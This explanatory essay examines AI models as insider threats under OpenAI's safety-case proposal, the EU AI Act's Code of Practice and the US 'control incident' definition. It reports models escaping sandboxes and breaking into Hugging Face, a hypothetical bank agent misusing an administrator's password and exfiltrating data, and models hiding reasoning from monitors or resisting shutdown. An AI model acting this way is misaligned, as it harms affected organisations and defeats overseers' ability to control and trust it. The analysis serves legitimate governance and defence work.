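If each of a bank's 1,000 employees independently had a 0.1% chance of being a bad insider, the chance of having at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the bank instead used 1,000 copies of one model, there would be a 99.9% chance that none were bad and a 0.1% chance that all of them were.

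The worse risk depends on how much harm one insider can do. If a single insider can leak the entire customer database, the copies are much safer, because the chance of having at least one bad insider is 0.1% instead of 63%. If the bank can survive one thief but not a thousand at once, it should prefer the people. Separation of duties is meant to stop an insider from doing serious harm alone, but it works only if the other approvers are honest when one isn't. It doesn't protect the bank from the copies, because if one is dishonest, they all are.

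Real approvers fall between these two extremes. Two managers may answer to the same dishonest boss, and models from two companies may have similar flaws because they were trained on similar text. Suppose that a tenth of each approver's 0.1% risk of failure comes from a cause they share. Both will then fail together once in 10,000 cases because of that cause, and their separate flaws add less than one in a million. This fairly small shared cause makes the pair about a hundred times as likely to fail as two independent approvers.

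The bank would therefore gain more by having a person, or a model with a different origin, check the agent than by adding another copy. A copy may catch a mistake that the first made by chance, but it is a poor safeguard against anything both learned in training. The same applies when developers use AI to supervise AI, and the reviewer's approval deserves less confidence the more closely the two models are related. OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, includes reviewer models that examine another model's reasoning and use of tools, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

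### Monitoring and deterrence

Monitoring works on employees because they leave traces and usually act slowly enough for somebody to notice. Employers cannot see what their staff are thinking, but a developer can get closer to this with a model. OpenAI uses classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text it produces at each step. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

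This advantage depends partly on what the model writes. OpenAI notes that monitors can more easily catch a model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. If graders penalise suspicious thoughts during training, a model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. OpenAI has therefore proposed that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning at all, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

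The bank would have less information than the developer. If the provider runs the model on its own computers, the bank probably sees only the agent's messages and actions. Even the developer's monitors would be unlikely to flag the slanted report on fraud-detection products unless somebody had specified what kind of slant to look for.

Deterrence relies on people having something to lose, such as their freedom or their career. Nobody has shown that a model weighs its own future in this way.

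The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. Such penalties somewhat resemble deterrence, but they work by changing the model's weights so that the behaviour becomes less likely, which does not require the model to fear anything. They also affect only behaviour that the grader detects. Threatening to shut down a deployed agent could even make matters worse if the agent resists being switched off before it finishes its task.

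Deterrence does work on the people who build models. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would hold the senior managers in charge of a training run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that this responsibility would also count in their performance reviews.

### Early intervention and withdrawal of access

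Many employees who harm their organisation become a threat gradually. A manager may notice that someone has money problems or a grievance and offer help before that person does any harm. This relies on visible warning signs and on the person's ability to change.

A deployed model's weights normally stay the same, so there may be no slow decline to notice. Training changes them gradually, though, and OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment throughout a reinforcement learning run to help decide whether to continue or change it. This is probably the nearest equivalent to helping an employee early, and only the developer can do it.

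After a model starts work, people may have only minutes to intervene. In September 2026, a model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses, to reach the internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed its records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point.

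The replay was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after the incident and knew what had happened. Still, an alert after half an hour is useful against an attack that takes more than a day, though it would be far too late for the bank's 02:14 transfer.

Developers could get more warning by recording failed attempts at misaligned behavior, just as a bank would want to know that an employee had tried and failed to open the vault. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI should count a misalignment incident as soon as a model shows intent or makes an attempt, even if a control blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons.

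Revoking an employee's access works because the employee is one person with a limited set of credentials. Once the badge and passwords stop working, that person can do little inside the organisation. A model is easier to cut off in one respect, because its operator also controls the computers it runs on. OpenAI can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company built this control into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team does not have to build its own.

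If a bank's AI agent copied its own weights to an outside server, cancelling the agent's account would not stop the copy from running there. This makes self-exfiltration much more serious than an employee walking out with a document.

Stopping a model also does not undo its influence. It may already have passed its flaw on to other models by writing their training data or grading their answers. OpenAI therefore wants developers to be able to identify all such uses so they can remove the effects. Widespread use also makes withdrawing a model expensive. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A bank that used one model for most of its software work might hesitate to do the same.

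### Alignment in OpenAI's safety case proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines that treat alignment as a requirement in its own right. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which failures can kill people have long used safety cases.

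The guidelines have three technical parts:

- Alignment training should make misaligned behaviour less likely. Developers should avoid rewarding reward hacks, check training data with both AI agents and people, and track whether models recognise tests. If recognition passes a set threshold, it should block the run.
- Containment should stop a model from escaping. Developers should use versions of the model from the training run itself to look for gaps in the sandbox and the network around it.
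- Monitoring should detect misaligned actions as they happen. A serious alert should reach a person on call and automatically pause the run before it leads to harm. Developers should also store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

To satisfy these guidelines, a developer would have to show that its sandbox holds and explain what it had done to make the model less likely to attack the sandbox. That explanation is the main thing alignment-first supporters want from a rule. OpenAI gives a similar reason for using alignment, security and monitoring together. Alignment reduces the likelihood of harmful actions, security limits what a model can affect, and monitoring helps people detect and respond to harmful actions that still occur.

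The proposal also separates duties among people, by letting the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each veto a training run. Their different responsibilities make them more independent than three copies of a model, but they all work for a company that wants to release models. Mowshowitz would ideally give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff too, so that they are not all held at one level of management.

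Outside assessors could help with this problem. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which co-published the memo on models as insiders. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An ordinary security audit might cover the last two claims but would be unlikely to examine what training had encouraged.

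It is unclear whether anyone can make a convincing safety case for a very capable model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and usually consider harm from its intended use, leaving adversarial use aside. A misaligned model is hard to fit into this method because it is inside the boundary but may act as an adversary would.

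Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Since companies are under heavy pressure to continue, he expects auditors to approve dangerous models based on unprincipled judgements. He is criticising a broader plan in which outside auditors could halt a company's development, but the difficulty also applies to OpenAI's proposal. Mowshowitz is more favourable. He doubts that the guidelines would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but thinks that fully implementing them would put developers "miles ahead" of where they are.

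The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. In its November account of its safeguards, OpenAI describes safety reviews at those stages too. The company says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain, and that alignment becomes more important as a model gains wider access. The bank would use its agent at that later stage. Better alignment training would help, because it shapes the model the bank receives, but the September guidelines do not require anyone to show that the model stays aligned when it works with the bank's own files, tools and instructions.

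## Laws and codes for frontier models that name the model as a source of harm

OpenAI's guidelines are only a proposal, but the EU has had binding rules for frontier models since August 2025. These rules are part of the AI Act and cover harm that starts in the model more fully than the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do. The most explicit wording, though, is in a voluntary code on how developers can comply.

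The rules apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for frontier models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The category doesn't depend on how customers use the model, so the bank's coding agent could run on a model that these rules cover, even though Article 15 probably doesn't cover the agent itself. The duties would then fall on the model's developer.

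### Article 55 and its recitals

Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity duty is in Article 55(1)(d), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces.

Unlike Article 15, point (d) specifies only what the provider has to protect and doesn't mention third parties or any other attacker. A provider therefore could not exclude its own model as a possible attacker by arguing that a model is not an outsider. But the protection is fairly narrow. When the bank's agent sent out a customer file, the model's weights stayed where they were, and point (d) hardly covers the bank's files. It would be relevant if a model copied its own weights out of the developer's data centre.

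The European Commission's *Recital 115* connects cybersecurity with risks from "malicious use or attacks" and lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. The reference to malicious use suggests that the legislators were mainly thinking of people. Some items on the list are broader. An accidental leak needs no attacker, and a model that disables its own monitoring has circumvented a safety measure, though a more natural example of circumvention is a user who tricks a model into answering a forbidden question. The recital could therefore cover a model that acts by itself, but it doesn't clearly do so.

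The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists systemic risks that need attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also states that a model's autonomy and access to tools affect the level of risk.

However, recital 110 describes systemic risks in general, which providers must assess and reduce under point (b) of Article 55. The Act therefore divides the risks as the outside-attacker view recommends, with theft under cybersecurity and misalignment under risk management. Unlike the high-risk rules, recital 110 expressly mentions alignment, so a provider would find it hard to argue that nobody could foresee misalignment.

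Point (b) covers only systemic risks, which must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. One leaked customer file at one bank would probably not qualify, but a model's tendency to misuse passwords it finds might, if thousands of companies used agents built on that model.

### Threat actors in the Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't define an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code that would fill in the details, and published it in July 2025. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten safety and security commitments for companies that sign it.

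The sixth commitment, on security, requires each signatory to write a Security Goal that specifies which threat actors its measures are meant to stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. The goal must include at least two kinds of actor, along with any others the signatory expects.

The first is the "non-state external threat", which Samwald and colleagues describe as a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group already has extensive infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target organisation. This describes an ordinary outside attacker in enough detail for a security team to plan a defence.

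The second is the insider threat, which the code defines as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive organisational resources. The examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that exfiltrates itself. Accidental leaks of a model also count as insider threats.

Under this definition, the model is a threat actor. The definition goes further than those of CISA and NPSA and has much the same effect as the wording change Martin and Mercer proposed. A company whose Security Goal considered only human insiders would not comply with the code.

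The definition also covers more models than the rest of the chapter does. In the code, "model" on its own normally means a frontier model, but "AI model" includes less capable ones. A developer therefore has to consider a small coding assistant that its engineers use if the assistant can access sensitive resources, such as a larger model's weights.

The word "hostile" could make the definition too narrow. The bank's agent copied source code to a faster server to finish its tests by morning, which most people would not call hostile. If a similar agent at an AI developer copied confidential research for the same reason, the company might argue that the definition did not apply. This argument would be weaker for self-exfiltration, which the code lists as an example of an insider threat and defines without reference to motive. The code also asks signatories to interpret its terms in light of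 its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

The drafters seem to have chosen their security terms carefully. They call the work of tracing how a systemic risk might lead to harm "risk modelling" rather than "threat modelling", because the latter has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. So they probably weren't using the term "insider threats" loosely when they included AI models in its definition.

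### Background checks and sandboxes

An appendix to the code lists measures against insider threats, which include "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". Some of the measures apply to staff and others to software.

| Aim | Measure in the code |
|---|---|
| Protect the weights from people who seek a job or contract to get access to them | Background checks on staff and contractors who have, or might get, access to unreleased weights or the systems that control that access |
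| Make staff aware of insider threats | Training on how to recognise and report them |
| Reduce the risk of self-exfiltration | Sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines |
| Reduce the risk of sabotage to a model's training or use | Checks of training data for signs of tampering |

Only the background checks are clearly limited to people. Staff training could cover both people and models, since the definition of an insider includes models. Engineers might learn to report an agent that keeps opening files unrelated to its task, as they would a colleague who did the same.

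The measure against sabotage, checking the training data, is the weakest of the four. It may reveal false records, whether a person or a model planted them. But developers also use models to write software, and a model could put a subtle fault into the program that runs the training, which a check of the data would not reveal. To guard against sabotage by a model, a signatory would also need to review code, which the appendix doesn't list as a measure against insiders.

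Controls in other parts of the code protect the weights regardless of the source of the threat. Signatories have to keep a register of every device that stores the weights, set alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and encrypt the weights in storage and during transport. They also have to harden the interfaces through which people and programs use the weights, for example by limiting how fast data can leave.

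Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte. At 100 megabytes per second, someone could copy them out in less than three hours. If the developer limits the outgoing connection to one megabyte per second, the same copy takes about eleven and a half days, which gives the security team far more time to respond to an alert. The calculation is the same whether a spy, a careless engineer or the model itself is copying the weights. The limit works less well if the developer forgets to restrict a second connection.

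Some of the checks on these measures still assume that insiders are human. Signatories must carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing" to validate their defences against insiders. The security appendix has no equivalent test for models, although Pistillo and colleagues recommend such tests for government work. The code does require evaluations of a model's tendencies, but they fall under its commitment on risk analysis, where a security team might not look for them.

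Signatories can replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same aims, and can introduce the measures in stages as their models become more capable. This flexibility is sensible, because a fixed list would soon be out of date. It also means two companies that follow the code may contain their models quite differently.

### Which models the security measures exclude

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anybody can download. The commitment also stops applying to a model once its developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

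This makes sense for theft. A criminal gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free, and nobody can steal weights that are already public. Likewise, a model that copies itself to an outside server adds little danger if people can already run a stronger model there.

This exemption makes less sense for sabotage or misuse of access. The harm a model can do inside an organisation depends largely on its permissions, which don't change when a better model becomes free to download. If the bank's agent ran on a model that fell behind the best downloadable one, the model's developer could drop the code's security measures for it, but the agent would be just as able to use an administrator's password.

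The exemption covers only the protection of the weaker model, so a company would still have to protect its frontier model from that weaker model if both ran on the same network. The weaker model also remains subject to the code's other commitments, including those on loss of control.

### Loss of control as a systemic risk

The code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They write that it may result from a model's misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in its goals, or power-seeking, among other causes.

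A signatory has to write scenarios for how such a loss might happen. It then gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The developer of the model behind the bank's agent might write a scenario in which agents at many customers begin to raise their own permissions and revoking their accounts doesn't stop them.

The company then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, using measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities and sometimes also its tendencies, plus a safety margin. The margin has to allow for errors in the tests and for the chance that someone or something will circumvent, disable or subvert the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before continuing to develop, sell or use the model.

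Several details in this process reflect the concerns of alignment researchers. The tests have to minimise the chance that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately performing badly. The list of possible sources of risk includes misalignment with human intent, collusion with other models, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties. One example of a safeguard is filtering out training data that might teach a model to give misleading accounts of its reasoning.

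Signatories also have to submit a specification of how they intend each model to behave, including which principles it should follow, how it should weigh conflicting instructions, and what it should refuse. In the earlier case of the bank that told its agent to hide overdraft fees, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, could use the specification to check whether the developer had intended the agent to obey such an instruction. However, the developer writes the specification, so the code doesn't settle whose intentions should prevail.

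The code's security commitment treats the model as a possible insider threat. Its safety commitments require the developer to examine the trained model, which is much of what alignment-first supporters want. The security measures can limit the damage if the safety measures fail.

The main weakness is that each company sets its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. The code requires outside evaluators in most cases, but it excuses a company that searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. That company must account for the added uncertainty in its decision, but it might not allow much for it if it is under pressure to release the model.

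### Five days to report self-exfiltration

If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the code requires the signatory to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware of that involvement. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to start the five days. The code expressly includes self-exfiltration and cyberattacks among these breaches.

The same reporting deadline applies whether a thief or the model took the weights. The code uses one definition for both, covering access to the weights or their transfer out of secure storage "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". Access alone meets this definition, so a model that opens the file containing its weights might trigger a report even if the network stops the transfer, provided the breach counts as serious.

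The company can send the initial report before it knows the cause, which suits cases like the bank's, where the first evidence doesn't reveal it. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the model involved, the chain of events as far as the company knows it, and any response. The root-cause analysis can follow in a later report, and the final version is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

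For other kinds of harm, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and fifteen to report serious damage to health, property or the environment. The fifteen-day limit also applies to breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The bank's 02:14 transfer might be such a breach because it exposed personal data, or it might fall under the five-day rule if it was serious enough.

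The developer would first have to hear about it. The bank, which is not a signatory, sees the agent's actions, while the developer may see only some of them. The code calls for companies to tell their customers about any direct reporting channels, but it can't require customers to use them.

The code defines a near miss as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. A near miss can oblige a company to update its risk assessment, but the code sets no separate deadline for reporting one. If a sandbox stopped a model from sending its weights to another server, regulators might therefore learn about the attempt much later than if it had succeeded, although either outcome would reveal the same tendency in the model.

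### A voluntary code for a binding law

The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. Companies can comply in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out, and following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has met its obligations.

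A company that doesn't sign the code is still bound by Article 55, which does not mention insiders. It could argue that it protects its weights adequately against people and deals with misalignment separately. The AI Office could reply that the code shows what experts consider adequate, and that a company using another method should achieve at least as much. That reply is reasonable, but Article 55 doesn't require anyone to call the model a threat actor.

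The code's chairs and vice-chairs also assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the duties for systemic risk, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover far more, because some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. Measures designed for the largest laboratories could be a heavy burden for a small company, which may give a future regulator one reason to relax them.

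Outsiders can find it hard to learn whether a company counts its own model among the actors its security must stop. Signatories have to describe their Security Goal in a report to the AI Office, with almost no redactions. But they have to publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove details that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets.

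Some developers publicly treat the model as a possible threat anyway. Google DeepMind's June 2026 framework uses the label "insider threat", which is close to the code's definition. OpenAI's September guidelines don't depend on that label, but their containment measures also treat the model as something that security has to stop.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) adds that a company can lose access to the EU market, and that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people to monitor AI companies. The Commission's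 statement announcing these powers listed loss of control among the risks providers must address.

The office used its powers for the first time later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office sent one set of requests, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies. In the other set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release.

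Mondaq describes the security questions as covering "physical, human and AI-related risks". "AI-related" could mean risks from the model itself or from criminals who use AI to attack a developer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Act's scientific panel that the questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which points more clearly to the model itself as a risk.

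That question is about the model's own conduct. The AI Office can demand only the information it needs to check compliance with the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it evidently thinks those rules relate to containment. But it may not consider a model a threat actor under the cybersecurity duty in point (d), because containment can also reduce systemic risk under point (b), and the office can ask about it without deciding which point applies.

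The requests followed incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to the report, which Constantin relays but had not independently verified, the AI Office found the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient and then sent formal requests.

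These cases may show how far the Act applies before a model is released. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Act does not apply for much of the period when a developer most needs to contain its model. The need is greatest then because alignment training is unfinished and testers deliberately give the model difficult tasks and powerful tools.

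The wording of the frontier-model rules suggests that they apply during a model's development. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from development as well as from sale and use. Recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by development and calls for cybersecurity protection, where appropriate, throughout the model's lifecycle. The code likewise calls for signatories to manage risks during development, before release. It would be odd if the Act required a company to assess the risk of a model escaping during development but did not cover an actual escape. But exemptions can produce odd results, and a company facing a fine would have good reason to invoke this one.

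## The US definition of an AI control incident and the problem of telling causes apart

US agencies have published voluntary guidance on what to do when an AI agent breaks its operator's limits. They wrote it mainly for training and testing, which the EU's research exemption may leave out. Their earlier guidance had treated the AI system as the target. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on how companies and the government can share information about AI security. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon of NIST, 2026) quotes the playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. It covers events that, without lawful authority, endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, other systems that the AI system enables or creates, or information stored on any of these systems.

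This definition doesn't mention an attacker, but it fits the bank's 02:14 transfer badly. Suppose the coding agent mistakenly sent out the customer file from an ordinary server that it had neither created nor enabled. Nothing happened to the agent itself, so a strict reader could conclude that this was not an AI cybersecurity incident. The definition would apply more easily if planted text had hijacked the agent, because that would have compromised the AI system's integrity.

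*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, classifies incidents by the role AI plays in them. The playbook's definition covers incidents in which an AI system is the victim or target, but not those in which it deceives people, for example by writing better phishing emails for an attacker.

At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed a second category for harm that results from an AI system's use or failure. This category included reward hacking, invented answers, and criminals' use of a model to help make a weapon. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, divided causes into intentional ones, such as backdoors, and unintentional ones, such as user error and "unauthorized decisions". Neither scheme had a category just for agents that break their operator's limits unprompted.

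### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA created the category of "control incident". They define it as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to limit the task or keep the agent under human oversight. ExecutiveGov reports that the full term is "SI control incident" because an executive order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

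An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it, even if the operator set the goal. When the bank's agent used an administrator's password to finish its tests by morning, that was a control incident, because the bank had asked for the tests but nobody had told the agent to use the password. When managers told the agent to write letters hiding overdraft fees, it followed its operator's instructions, so this was not a control incident even though the letters were unlawful.

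The limits the agent breaks can be explicit or implicit. Including implicit limits is sensible, because no bank would think to write a rule against using every password an agent might find in a forgotten file. But it also lets an operator claim afterwards that a limit was obvious when nobody had thought of it. The agencies reduce this problem by recommending that operators give agents clear instructions about a task's scope and any restrictions.

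The definition does not specify what counts as "significant". Organisations are supposed to develop their own criteria and severity scores, and the agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work. Two developers could therefore record the same event differently, which would make their totals hard to compare.

A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the administrator's password had expired before the agent tried it, the attempt would probably be a near-miss. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that near-misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows a single failure.

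Under the US definition, an agent that escapes from a sandbox can cause a control incident even if it touches nothing outside and does no harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, instead uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The harmless escape would be at most a hazard in the OECD's terms.

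### Ten practices in five stages

The document contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA particularly has in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to deployers, so the bank can use them, though it is not the main audience.

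The practices follow the stages of an incident:

- To prepare, organisations limit what agents can access, test those limits and rehearse their response.
- To detect incidents, they monitor agents for unexpected activity and keep the monitors out of the agents' reach.
- To respond, they preserve evidence and shut down the unwanted activity.
- To recover, they check and strengthen containment before any agent resumes work.
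- To report, they inform affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

Much of this is ordinary security work, such as least privilege and restricted network access, which helps whatever the cause of an event. The definition is more unusual because it classifies events by their cause.

### Whether the older definition was enough

The definition of an incident in section 3552(b)(2) of title 44 of the US Code does not depend on the cause. It covers unauthorised threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and actual or imminent breaches of law, security rules or acceptable-use policies. The law governs federal agencies, but NIST uses the definition in guidance for organisations of all kinds.

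The 02:14 transfer meets this definition under all four causes, so the older wording already covered a great deal of harm caused by models. It also covered some near-misses, since an imminent threat is enough to meet the definition.

NIST explains the definition more narrowly than it is worded. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) quote the statute in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, then give seven examples of incidents, all involving an attacker. A security team trained on these examples would naturally look for an intruder first. Nelson and colleagues also say that organisations have no direct control over their adversaries' tactics. But the developer of a misbehaving agent has some control because it can retrain the agent or switch it off, which is a good reason to give such cases their own guidance.

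NIST, NSA and CISA identify a control incident by its cause, which is an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by what it harms. One event can be both, such as when an AI agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. The agencies also list control incidents that may have nothing to do with cybersecurity, such as an agent moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authority.

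These examples show a gap in the first half of the statute. If the bank's agent pays an invoice that nobody approved, it may leak nothing and leave every record accurate. But the second half could apply if the payment breaks a security or acceptable-use policy. Organisations usually write acceptable-use policies for staff, so the bank would have to make clear that its policy also covers agents. If it did, the two definitions would overlap more than the agencies' examples suggest.

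### Prompt injection and backdoors

A footnote excludes actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model. The agencies consider such actions instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer defends a similar distinction between jailbreaks, where a person tries to make a model misbehave, and cases where nobody told the model to do anything wrong.

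The exclusion is harder to apply than it looks, partly because of the word "adversarial". The comment in the software library might have read "send test output to this address" because a programmer wrote it years ago for colleagues who used a server there. If the bank's agent obeyed the comment and sent the customer file to that address, its action would be uninstructed under the definition's wording, because the programmer isn't the agent's operator and meant no harm. If a criminal had written the same comment to steal data, the action would be instructed. An investigator would therefore need to know why the comment was written, even though the agent did the same thing for the same reason in both cases.

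Other events have more than one cause. An attacker's text might tell the agent to send out a customer file, and the firewall might block the transfer. If the agent then finds an administrator's password and opens the firewall, it has chosen that method itself, even though the attacker set the goal. Under the footnote's phrase "primary cause", opening the firewall could count as a separate control incident. That seems the better reading, because an agent that gets past a firewall to carry out a stranger's request might do the same for its own operator.

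A backdoor is the hardest cause to recognise because the attacker may have finished work months before the bank bought the agent. Until someone finds evidence of tampering, the model will appear to be pursuing its own aim, and an investigator could reasonably record the attack as a control incident.

### Classifying the 02:14 transfer

The same transfer belongs in different categories depending on its cause.

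| Cause of the transfer | Meets the statutory definition? | Control incident? | What the investigator has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen token | Yes | No | The agent itself did not send the file |
| Prompt injection | Yes | No | The agent followed planted text whose writer was an adversary |
| Mistake | Yes | Yes, if significant | Nobody directed the transfer, and it broke one of the bank's limits |
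| Aim of the model's own | Yes | Yes, if significant | The same as for a mistake |

The last two rows have the same answer because the definition depends on whether anyone directed the agent, which an investigator can often determine from outside evidence. The investigator can classify the event without deciding whether the agent was confused or wanted to expose a fraud, which is the hardest question about the bank's case.

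The agencies recommend keeping model weights, copies of the environment, network logs, reasoning traces, rejected actions and time-stamped records that nobody can alter unnoticed, according to a summary by lawyers in the National Law Review. To check for a stolen token, the bank could compare its network log with the records of the agent's harness, the software that passes the model's commands to its tools. If the harness recorded no command to send a file at 02:14, somebody else probably used the token.

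To test for an injection, investigators need everything the agent read before the transfer. They could then rebuild the environment and run the agent many times both with and without the suspicious comment. If the agent sends the file only when the comment is present, the comment is the likely cause, but investigators would still need to find out who wrote it.

Similar experiments could help distinguish a mistake from an aim of the model's own. Investigators can't replay an employee's night at work, but they could rerun the model after correcting the misleading address in the old sample file, or after removing the signs of fraud from the customer records, and see which change stops the transfers.

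However, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents difficult to reproduce. Suppose the agent sends the file in only one run out of 1,000. The chance of seeing a transfer in 50 independent reruns is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. The bank would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A failed attempt to reproduce the transfer is therefore weak evidence that the agent was not responsible.

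The agent's own explanation cannot replace this work. The Eurasia Review article advises investigators to rely on tool logs, network records and the accounts of affected people, and to separate observed behaviour from theories about what the agent intended. The US agencies also want people to verify the key facts and want models from a different family to cross-check them.

Without the provider's help, the bank might rule out a stolen token and find a planted comment, but it could hardly search the model for a backdoor.

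### Acting before the cause is known

In an article that BeyondTrust sponsored on the technology site BleepingComputer, a BeyondTrust expert argues that excluding prompt injections and backdoors from the definition is difficult in practice. While an incident is unfolding, the expert says, investigators usually don't know the agent's intent and have only an identity, its permissions and a log of actions. The expert thinks they should first ask whose credentials the agent used, and leave the reason until later. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises the article.

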